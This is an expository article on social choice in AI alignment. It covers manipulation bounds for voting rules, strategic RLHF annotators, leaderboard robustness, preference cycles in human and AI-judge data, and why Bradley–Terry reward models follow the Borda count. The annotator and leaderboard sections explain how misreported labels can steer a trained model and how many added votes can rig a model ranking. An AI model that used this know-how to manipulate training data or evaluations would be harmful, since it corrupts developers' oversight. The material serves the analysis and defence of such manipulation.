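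Veto is an exception, because the last-placed alternative cannot win this way. Voters who prefer it to the current winner already veto something else, so they can only move their vetoes among the other alternatives. The last-placed alternative keeps all its vetoes and the others still share the same total, so at least one of them has fewer.

These results make manipulation seem less alarming than the B/√n law alone does. When a small coalition changes the winner, the alternatives usually had almost equal scores. But a score only measures popularity under a particular rule, and two equally popular alternatives can have very different consequences. If a group were evenly split between a cautious policy and a reckless one, a few strategic voters could decide which it adopted.

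### How many voters the limits require

The B/√n law and the exponential bound both hold when the number of alternatives, m, is fixed and there are enough voters. Xia notes that the constants in both may again grow exponentially with m.

The factor of p^(−3/2) that Flanigan and colleagues found in general smoothed bounds can be enormous even with few alternatives. Under Mallows noise with φ = 0.1 and five alternatives, the smallest probability p belongs to a complete reversal of the voter's ranking, and equals

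0.1¹⁰ / (1.1 × 1.11 × 1.111 × 1.1111) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 7 in 100 billion. Raised to the power −3/2, this gives a factor of about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. The bound divides that factor by √n, so even if we ignore its other constants, it stays above 1 until n exceeds 3 × 10³⁰.

The bound may be this weak only because the proof is crude, so Flanigan and colleagues analysed Mallows noise directly. They asked how large n must be before manipulation becomes unlikely from every starting profile.

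For plurality, the chance that some group of B voters can change the winner for any reason is at most of order B × m^(5/2)/√(φn), plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n. For Borda it is at most of order B × m⁴/√(φn). Both are polynomial in m and 1/φ. When B grows as n^p, with p below 1/2, plurality needs n to be much larger than (m⁵/φ)^(1/(1−2p)), and Borda needs the same with m⁸ in place of m⁵. (The paper's summary table prints the exponent as 1/(1−p), which doesn't match its own propositions.)

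Veto behaves very differently. Suppose every voter starts with a and b in the top two places, and the other alternatives are each last equally often. The probability that noise moves a or b to the bottom of a given ballot is at most φ^(m−2). If this happens on no ballot, a and b tie with no vetoes, and any voter who prefers a can make it the only winner by putting b last. With ten alternatives, φ = 0.1 and a million voters, a single voter can manipulate the result with a probability of at least 99%. The B/√n law covers this model too, because it is neutral, but the probability of manipulation under veto cannot start to decline as 1/√n until n is around 10⁸ or more.

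Maximin has a similar weakness because it depends on pairwise majorities, and noise seldom swaps two alternatives that are far apart on a ballot. The next table applies the results to a single manipulator with φ = 0.1 and omits unknown constants.

| Rule | Condition on the number of voters | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Sufficient: well above m⁵/φ | 31,000 | 32 million |
| Borda | Sufficient: well above m⁸/φ | 3.9 million | 260 billion |
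| Veto | Necessary: at least about 1/φ^(m−2) | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Maximin | Necessary: at least about 1/(m × φ^⌊m/4⌋) | 2 | 5,000 |

Flanigan and colleagues see a clear separation between the first two rules and the last two, and they are right for very large m. At practical sizes, the table supports the narrower conclusion that veto is a poor choice when there are many alternatives and little noise, since no realistic number of voters would be enough. The table doesn't show that maximin needs more voters than Borda with 20 alternatives, because it gives the number of voters that would be sufficient for Borda but the number that is necessary for maximin. Borda could need far fewer than 260 billion voters, and maximin could need far more than 5,000.

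Flanigan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how sensitive each rule is to small changes in the ballots. When noise swaps two neighbours on a ballot, their Borda scores always change, so an exact tie is unlikely to survive across many ballots. The same swap affects veto only if it involves the bottom two places, and it affects the majority between two candidates only if those two are swapped. The pattern therefore depends heavily on the noise model. If voters made large errors more often, for instance because some filled in the ballot upside down, last places would change more often and veto would need fewer voters.

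## Annotators who misreport to steer a model

In RLHF, an annotator who cares how the trained model behaves might lie when comparing responses, to move the model towards her own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators who systematically misreport to reinforce narratives they favour.

### What a strategic annotator can gain

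In their model, each response has d numerical features, and each annotator has a weight for every feature. An annotator's reward from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. The developer gives each annotator a fixed set of comparisons. An honest annotator answers them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from her own weights, while a strategic one answers as if she had different weights. Larger weights make answers more consistent, so a strategic annotator can exaggerate a preference by always answering in its favor. She wants the trained model to maximize her expected reward under her true weights, while the developer wants to maximize the average reward across all n annotators.

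Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). One annotator cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), and a second annotator has weights (0, 1). A developer who learns these weights and adds up the rewards gets 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the model gives a, which is worth 1/2 to the first annotator. If she pretends to dislike the second feature and answers as though her weights were (1, −1), the total for a drops to 1/2 and the total for b stays at 3/4. The model then gives b, which is worth 3/4 to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

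One annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine annotators each put a weight of 1/9 on the first of three features, and a tenth puts a weight of 1 on the second. Response a has almost one unit of the first feature and nothing else. Response b has 0.01 units of the second feature and slightly more of the third than a has of the first. Nobody cares about the third feature, but if the tenth annotator claims a weight of 1 on it, b wins. The group's total reward drops from almost 1 to 0.01, and she gains 0.01. The lie succeeds because the largest weight she can claim equals the combined weight of the other nine. If each of the nine put a weight of 1 on the first feature, their total for a would be about 9, and she could not outweigh it. A developer can therefore limit this kind of damage by capping how strong any one annotator's preferences can appear.

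### The cost of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for any strategyproof method, there are cases in which the group's average reward is only about 1/n of the best possible.

The proof gives every response its own feature, so that annotators can hold any ranking. Each annotator gets a reward of 1 from her favourite response, slightly less than 1 from her second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that always picks one response must either always pick the favourite of one annotator, the dictator, or choose between two fixed responses. The dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. With n annotators, the total reward is then about 1 when it could have been almost n. A method restricted to two responses does badly when everyone dislikes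 both.

Lotteries don't avoid the problem, because Gibbard later showed that strategyproof lotteries only mix these two kinds of rule. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favourite, which they rate 1, but share a second choice, which they rate almost 1, and rate everything else about 0. If the developer draws an annotator at random and uses her favourite, the average reward is about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. This is a worst case, and the loss in a typical dataset may be much smaller.

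### The Median-of-MLEs method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after maximum likelihood estimates and has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, containing the weights that are plausible given her answers.
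3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could respond to prompts, by its lowest expected reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a feature, the average is 0.53 and the median is 0.5. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average rises to 1.9 but the median stays at 0.5.

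This isn't enough by itself, so the method also assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then pushes a feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. An annotator who likes the feature wants a positive median, and the most she can do to get one is report a positive weight. If the estimates are perfect, honest reporting is therefore always her best strategy.

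This assumption is strong, since a response that covers a topic more thoroughly is usually longer. When it fails, annotators can manipulate the median too. Suppose three annotators have weights (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 1) on the two features, and the responses are a and b from before, where more of the first feature means less of the second. The median weights are 0.7 and 0.4, which give a a score of 0.55 and b a score of 0.525. The first annotator prefers b. If she claims a weight of 0 on the second feature, the median for that feature drops to 0.1, a's score drops to 0.4, and b wins.

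Even when the assumption holds, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, because they can change the sign of a median. If each annotator makes q comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ an annotator gains at most

C × κ × √((d + ln(n/δ))/q)

by misreporting. C is a constant, and κ is larger when her comparisons provide little information about some of the policies that the model could adopt. (The paper writes k for the number of annotators and n for the number of comparisons.) To halve this limit, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from her.

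The guarantee for the group is weaker. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most √(d/n) + n√(d/q). The second term is no larger than the first only if q is at least n³, which for 100 annotators means a million comparisons each. The real loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee is not very informative when each annotator makes a few hundred comparisons.

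The first term also depends on a claim in the preprint's proof that the median weight approaches the average as annotators are added. The proof applies this to a broad class of distributions that includes skewed ones, for which it is false. If 60% of annotators have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40% have a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, however many annotators there are. The median policy would minimise a feature that the developer should maximise. The abstract of the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues published at NeurIPS still states that the method converges to the best policy, but this is safe to assume only when preferences are roughly symmetric around their average.

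### Settling each query by a vote

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which methods are strategyproof when participants report their weights directly, so that the weights don't have to be estimated. They treat each query to the deployed model as a choice between two responses, and allow the model to choose at random. A participant cares about the model's impact, which is how much it changes the average level of each feature compared with tossing a coin on every query. Her expected reward is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by her weight on that feature.

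A method is strategyproof exactly when, for each participant, the other participants' reports determine which impacts are available and the method gives her the one she likes best. It is hard to list all such methods because this must hold for every participant at once, but Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a useful family called voting by issues. Participants vote on each query separately, and an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. Exaggeration is useless because only the direction of a preference counts. A participant also can't gain on one query by voting against her own preference on another, because the method decides each query separately.

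Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It draws a participant at random and follows her preferences, which has the same average impact as choosing each response with a probability equal to its share of the vote. A single model that randomises its responses can match this impact, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to hold a lottery over separate models. Every participant then gets the same expected reward as from the lottery.

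Random dictatorship can still greatly reduce the group's total reward. Suppose 90 of 100 participants have a weight of −1 on some feature and ten have a weight of 10. Raising the feature gives the higher total reward, but a random dictator lowers it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the proportional loss has no upper limit. They also tested the method on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In these datasets it lost only a limited share of the possible reward, because small groups with intense preferences rarely faced large, mildly opposed majorities. The test measures the reward lost by using a strategyproof method if these answers are honest, and doesn't measure how often people misreport.

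Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels regardless of who gave them, has the same impact as following a randomly drawn annotator's answer to each query. If annotators answer without noise, pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing methods are not strategyproof, but they studied methods that estimate separate rewards and then optimise the model for them. The result for pooled RLHF requires the training queries to match those in deployment and the model to choose responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. Training a model to favour the highest-scoring response violates the second condition, and an annotator may then be able to gain by exaggerating.

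### How few votes change a leaderboard

Public leaderboards of language models are the best place to measure how sensitive fitted rankings are. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare the responses of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of votes whose removal would change the order. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. The table shows how many removed votes were enough to change which model ranked first, though removing fewer might also be enough.

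| Dataset | Votes removed | Total votes (N) | √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 240 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 | 49,938 | 223 |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 102 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 173 |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 156 |
| MT-bench, votes by a language model | 40 | 2,400 | 49 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 58 |

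In a close election, a coalition of order √n can often change the winner. This makes √N a yardstick here, but a rough one, because each pair of models accounts for only a fraction of the comparisons. Every row except the last is below √N, and the human votes on Chatbot Arena are far below it. The top two models there were close to tied, and there was little statistical support for naming either one the best.

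Bradley–Terry fitting also gives more influence to votes with unexpected results, because each vote changes the scores in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it into first place.

Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove with hindsight, so these numbers don't mean that two people could have planned the change. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The fragility also isn't limited to human taste, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking of the NBA. MT-bench was the most robust of the language model datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses carefully designed questions and, for the human votes, expert annotators.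 It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, because the manipulator has to add new votes and can't remove other people's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many with a simulated leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes, for which √N is about 1,300. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 added votes, equal to 0.04% of all votes and 3.5% of the votes involving that model. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The paper says moving a model one place takes under 1,000 votes, but one such move in its results, from third to fourth, took 3,125. In the simulations of *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 added votes raised models by about 4 to 10 places on average.

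Both papers describe what could happen on an unprotected site. Chatbot Arena's developers said in the first paper that they knew of no real attempts. The site already had bot detection and rate limits, and they were adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. Such measures matter even under a strategyproof rule, which only removes the incentive to answer dishonestly. Random dictatorship, for example, requires the developer to fix each person's weight in advance, but a visitor who can vote a thousand times under different names can increase her own weight without misreporting anything.

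### How training comparisons differ from ballots

An election has one winner, so a single vote usually has no effect but occasionally changes the result. A model that chooses responses at random has no such threshold. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted annotators would honestly choose a response 73% of the time but decides to choose it every time. That response's share of the labels rises by 0.27 percentage points, and the model's behaviour shifts slightly. The B/√n law therefore doesn't describe this case. It becomes more relevant when a developer uses the scores to pick a single best response, because a small change in them can then change which response wins.

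A reward model also applies what it learns from an annotator's comparisons to prompts she never saw, whereas a vote in an election affects only that contest. This makes her influence wider than a voter's and harder for her to predict. If she pretends to dislike long answers to one kind of question, she may get shorter answers to other questions where she wanted detail.

Annotators usually don't know how others have answered either, and a lie that helps an annotator given one set of answers can hurt her given another. In the first example, the annotator with weights (1, 0) gained by claiming (1, −1). If we add a response c with features (0.7, −1), the lie still works when the other annotator's weights are (0, 1). But when they are (0, 0.4), she already gets b by answering honestly, which is worth 0.75 to her, and the lie makes the model choose c, which is worth 0.7. This uncertainty probably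 discourages elaborate lies more than simple exaggeration.

Finally, developers see only the answers, so they can't easily tell strategy from error. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as answering according to false weights. They exclude flipping individual answers because an annotator who does that may be correcting noise. Careless answers can also distort a ranking. Huang and colleagues summarise a case study by Zhao and co-authors in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena could have come from inattentive visitors, from people with unusual tastes, or from prompts on which the weaker model really did better.

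Filters for suspicious voters face the same difficulty. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a defence that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern and flags anyone whose votes would come from an ordinary user less than 1% of the time. If it works as designed, it will flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 ordinary users. It will also flag honest people whose preferences differ from the majority's, and a developer who discards their votes loses disagreement that an aggregation method is supposed to take into account.

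## Checking for cycles in real preference data

A Condorcet winner can be almost certain or very unlikely depending on the model, so it helps to count how often real votes have one. Large political elections nearly always do, but small polls, which are closer in size to most annotation projects, often don't.

### Elections and online polls

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) did the same for rankings from sports, music charts and statistical indicators. They resampled these rankings so that every election had 30 voters and 15 alternatives.

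| Data | Number of elections | Average alternatives | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% (536) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% (1,056) |
| Boehmer and Schaar's rankings | 500 from each of 12 datasets | 15 | 30 | 86% |
| Polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

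In every row, a Condorcet winner must beat each rival outright. The last column doesn't give the frequency of cycles, because a tie can leave no Condorcet winner even without a cycle, and losing candidates can form a cycle even when there is a winner. The averages for the internet polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. The US collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.

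Electorate size explains part of the spread. If 52% of a population prefers a to b, most people in a random group of 33 will prefer b about 41% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time in a group of 5,001. Ties are also more common in small groups. If a population is evenly split between two alternatives, a random group of 30 voters will tie 14% of the time, and a group of 70,000 will tie 0.3% of the time. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, 14% of elections have no outright Condorcet winner, but more than half of these (8% of all elections) have a weak Condorcet winner, which loses to nobody but ties with at least one rival.

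A Condorcet winner also has to beat more rivals when there are more alternatives. Under impartial culture, a large group ranking nine alternatives would have no Condorcet winner about 45% of the time. Among the internet polls, 26% have none. The comparison is rough because the polls vary widely in size, but it suggests their voters agree more than random voters would.

The elections in Boehmer and Schaar's collection all have the same number of voters and the same number of alternatives, so size cannot explain the differences between them. When the voters nearly agree, as with daily music charts from the same month, about 96% of elections have a Condorcet winner. When the voters are twelve indicators of the quality of life in cities, only 37% do, and another 28% have a weak Condorcet winner. A city can do well on some indicators and badly on others, so the indicators can rank the cities very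 differently.

The high rate of Condorcet winners in US elections holds even when no candidate has a majority of first choices. One-sided contests could inflate the overall rate, since a candidate whom most voters rank first is automatically the Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) collects 182 elections without a first-choice majority and reports that earlier work on 147 of them found only one without a Condorcet winner.

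Even when a Condorcet winner exists, a voting rule may not choose it. Plurality and Borda each failed to do so in 12% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections that had a Condorcet winner. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) measures similar failures in committee elections using an "axiom violation rate", the share of profiles on which a rule breaks a given condition. The profiles are mostly simulated, and none of the conditions measures cycles or manipulation.

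### The cycle in Oakland

In November 2022, voters in Oakland, California, chose a school director from three candidates. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, found a majority cycle in the 26,432 ballots:

- Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, a margin of 48.
- Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, a margin of 256.
- Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, a margin of 599.

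Todd and Volić give margins of 46, 299 and 557. The two counts may treat irregular ballots differently, but they show the same cycle.

Oakland's rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Manigo had 8,190 first choices, Hutchinson 8,227 and Resnick 10,015, so the rule eliminates Manigo, and Hutchinson then beats Resnick. If Hutchinson had received 38 fewer first choices, he would have been eliminated first and Resnick would have beaten Manigo. A software error produced this outcome by leaving out 235 ballots with a blank or write-in first choice, which put Hutchinson last. Resnick took office but resigned after officials found the error, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

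The other US election without a Condorcet winner was a 2021 council race in Minneapolis, where the three majorities in the cycle had margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes. McCune points out that voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so the cycle might have disappeared if they had ranked all five.

Both cycles depend on one very narrow majority. If the Oakland ballots were a random sample from a larger population with exactly the same preferences, another sample of the same size would show the cycle only about 58% of the time, by the normal approximation. This sampling uncertainty matters for annotators, who usually represent a larger group, but not for the election, because the people who voted were the ones entitled to decide.

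### Human judgments of AI outputs

Few studies have directly measured cyclic majorities in human feedback. Finding such a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several people's judgments on every pair, and many datasets don't have both. For example, *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison but only 10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts. With about two responses per prompt, almost no prompt can show a cycle. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is more promising. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries ranked responses by personal preference, so researchers could look for cycles wherever several annotators ranked the same responses. Liu and colleagues argue that cycles among responses are likely, but they rely on theorems about impartial culture and the Plackett–Luce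 model.

The closest measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which two panels of five professional designers ranked images from four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts. If the designers had ranked at random, 21.1% of prompts would have had a cycle among the four images. The observed rate was at or below this on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four.

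On the other five criteria, the cycle counts alone cannot distinguish the designers from random raters. Eighty prompts are too few to detect a small difference. Random raters would produce about 17 cyclic prompts, and the designers would have to produce ten or fewer for a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect a difference. Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely the designers' rankings matched and how decisive their majorities were. On every criterion, the designers differed from random raters on at least two of the three measures, so they did share some preferences. But a panel of five will often produce cycles even when the wider population has a clear order, and the rates don't show how many cycles would persist with more designers.

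Cycles are easier to find when the voters measure different things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics as voters that rank language models, and reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The six metrics include accuracy, running time and output length, which often favour different models. A subject counted as cyclic if any of the 20 possible sets of three metrics produced a cycle among any three models. The result shows that such cycles exist, but the 51 of 57 figure greatly overstates how often a particular set of metrics would produce a cycle on a particular set of models.

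### AI judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators to compare responses. If the model's answers form a cycle, the model is inconsistent, but majority votes can cycle even when each person is consistent.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare responses from three models at a time, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23% whichever models it compared. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would form a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates fit the paper's suggestion that it couldn't tell which responses were better.

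The inconsistencies largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, and they found no cycle among the 20 models they compared. A leaderboard can therefore be consistent even if the judge's answers on individual prompts are not, but this doesn't help a developer who trains on those individual answers.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a lower rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses. It also reports that asking a judge to reason step by step before choosing between two responses made its choices more accurate but less transitive. A lower cycle rate therefore does not always mean a better judge.

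These rates don't show whether the inconsistencies are random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by repeating each comparison many times. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, such as choosing the funnier of two jokes or deciding who should be sacrificed when a car is out of control. Each task had 50 items, and they presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings. Their null hypothesis was that a model gives each item one score and adds independent noise to each comparison. Under this hypothesis, if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a must beat c at least as often as the higher of those two rates, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.

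The models violated strong stochastic transitivity far more than the null hypothesis allows in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. A violation is not always a cycle, because strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the absence of cycles. If a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time and a beats c only 60% of the time, the condition fails without a cycle. But some violations were cycles. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

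Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent orderings, much as an electorate contains several camps. They fitted the same kind of mixture to human answers on the car dilemmas and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orderings. A lasting cycle among consistent people requires several orderings, but most mixtures of orderings don't cycle.

### How sparse labels create false cycles

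Many apparent cycles come from having too few labels. Suppose that a share p of the population prefers a to b, the same share prefers b to c, and the same share prefers a to c, with p above one half. The true majorities form the ranking a b c. If we collect one independent label on each pair, the labels form a cycle in two cases. Either the first two labels match the majority and the third doesn't, or the third matches and the first two don't. So

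P(false cycle) = p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

If each pair in a set of three responses gets one independent label, the chance of a cycle is 24% when a 60% majority supports the same ranking on every pair, and 9% when the majority is 90%. If the three responses are equally good, the chance is 25%. A dataset with single labels on 1,000 triples could therefore contain 240 cycles even though a 60% majority supports a consistent ranking in every triple.

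Developers can estimate the false-cycle rate from repeated labels. Two independent labels on the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the false-cycle rate is half the disagreement rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same side 58.6% of the time when their first preference was slight and 73.9% of the time when it was strong. If all three pairs in a triple were this noisy, the false-cycle rates would be about 21% and 13%.

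The first figure comes from only 29 choices, 17 of which were repeated, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Some people may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, which would make the formula overstate the rate. But labels from different people probably disagree more than one person's repeated labels.

Collecting more labels on each pair usually helps. With an odd number k of independent labels, let q be the chance that their majority matches the population's:

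q = the sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j) over all j above k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j labels out of k. The false-cycle rate is then q(1 − q), which Hoeffding's inequality limits to at most exp(−2k(p − 1/2)²). The table gives the actual rates.

| Labels per pair | All majorities 60% | All majorities 75% | All majorities 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 22% | 9% | 0.8% |
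| 11 | 19% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 13% | 0.3% | below 0.001% |
| 101 | 2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Five labels per pair are enough to prevent most chance cycles when people largely agree, but they make little difference when only 60% of people favor the preferred response in each pair. When three responses are equally good, chance cycles still appear 25% of the time, however many labels we add.

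More labels per pair can make false cycles more common when one pair is tied and the others are not, much as in the population Tsetlin and colleagues describe. If 75% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and a and c are tied, the chance of a cycle rises from 31% with one label per pair to nearly 50% with 25. A high cycle rate therefore doesn't prove that the population's majorities cycle.

Asking each annotator to rank all the responses makes cycles less likely, because a single annotator's ranking cannot contain a cycle. With three annotators and three equally good responses, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%, compared with 25% for independent labels on separate pairs.

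If false cycles lead a developer to switch to a method that can represent cycles, the preference estimates become less accurate, and the trained model may learn to exploit the errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares such a method with one that fits a reward to each response, in cases where a single reward explains the preferences. The first method estimates each pair only from that pair's labels, while the second pools all the comparisons that include a given response. With ten responses and five labels per pair, the first method has five labels for each estimate, and the second has 45 labels involving each response.

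### Testing whether a cycle is real

A cycle in the population requires three majorities, so a test should ask whether the labels support all of them. The following procedure does this:

1. Use the existing labels to find candidate cycles. Then collect k new labels on each of the three pairs, because a search through many triples will find some cycles by chance.
2. For each pair, subtract the new labels that go against the cycle from those that agree with it, and divide the result by √k to get a score z.
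3. Treat the cycle as real, at the 5% level, only if the smallest of the three scores is above 1.645. When k is small, use exact binomial probabilities instead.

With 100 labels per pair, at least 59 must agree with the cycle on every pair. Testing three pairs needs no correction, because if the cycle isn't real, at least one of its majorities doesn't exist in the population, and that pair will pass with a probability of at most about 5%. With several candidate cycles, the 5% should be divided by the number of candidates.

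Failing to find a cycle doesn't show that the majorities are transitive. The developer can rule out a cycle by showing that one of the three responses beats both of the others or loses to both. They should pick this response using the old labels, then test its two majorities on the new ones. If neither this test nor the test for a cycle succeeds, the labels are not enough to tell whether the majorities cycle.

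The Oakland ballots would fail this test if they were treated as a sample from a larger population. About 22,700 voters expressed a preference between Manigo and Hutchinson, so Manigo's lead of 48 votes gives a score of 0.32.

The number of labels needed to confirm a cycle depends on its weakest majority. If all three majorities in a real cycle are 60%, and different people judge each pair, about 240 labels per pair give an 80% chance of confirming the cycle. For the three Mallows camps described earlier, whose majorities are 52.4%, the test needs more than 4,000 labels per pair.

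If every member of a small panel ranks all three responses, the panel can't produce a statistically significant cycle. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the weakest majority can't exceed two thirds of the panel. Under the exact binomial test, a two-thirds majority first becomes significant with 30 annotators, at 20 votes to 10. Five designers' rankings for a single prompt can form a cycle, but they are too few to confirm that the wider population has one.

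The same limit helps identify other causes. If everyone is consistent and the same population judges every pair, the three shares that agree with a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. Shares of 80%, 75% and 70% add up to 225%. If sampling error can't explain the excess, either annotators are inconsistent or different teams are judging different pairs by different standards. The developer should then check the annotators and instructions before concluding that people's values conflict.

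The scores also assume independent labels. When annotators share training sessions, their errors may be correlated, which would make the scores too high. A developer can allow for this by repeatedly resampling sessions, each with all its labels, and checking how often each majority still holds.

Many datasets have thousands of prompts but only a few labels on each, which is too few to test any single cycle. A developer can instead test whether the dataset as a whole has more cycles than noise would produce. To do this, the developer fits a model without cycles, uses it to simulate many datasets with the same number of labels on each pair, and compares the number of cycles in the real and simulated data. The fitted model must allow a narrow majority between a and c alongside wide majorities for a over b and b over c. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow this, so it would predict too few cycles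 from noise, and the developer could mistake the excess in the data for genuine cycles.

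## What reward models do with majority preferences

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response one score, so it produces a ranking whether or not the annotators' majority preferences form one. If every pair gets equally many judgments and the scores can take any values, the result is the Borda ranking. This can differ from the majority ranking when there is one, and it doesn't show when the majority preferences cycle. In practice, reward models compute scores from features of the responses, which limits the scores they can give. As a result, a model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

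### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda result for preference learning from mixed groups, building on related work from 2014. Let p(a, b) be the share of judgments that prefer a to b, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The model's prediction for p(a, b) is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Training minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

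−p(a, b) × ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) × ln σ(r(b) − r(a))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For r(a), this means that

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all b other than a = sum of p(a, b) over all b other than a

If every annotator ranks every response, the right-hand side is a's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. So the fitted model matches each response's total win rate, but it may not match the result for a particular pair.

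To show that the scores follow the Borda order, we add σ(r(a) − r(a)) = 1/2 to the left-hand side, which then equals S(r(a)), where S(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. The function S is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r, and responses with equal Borda scores have equal r.

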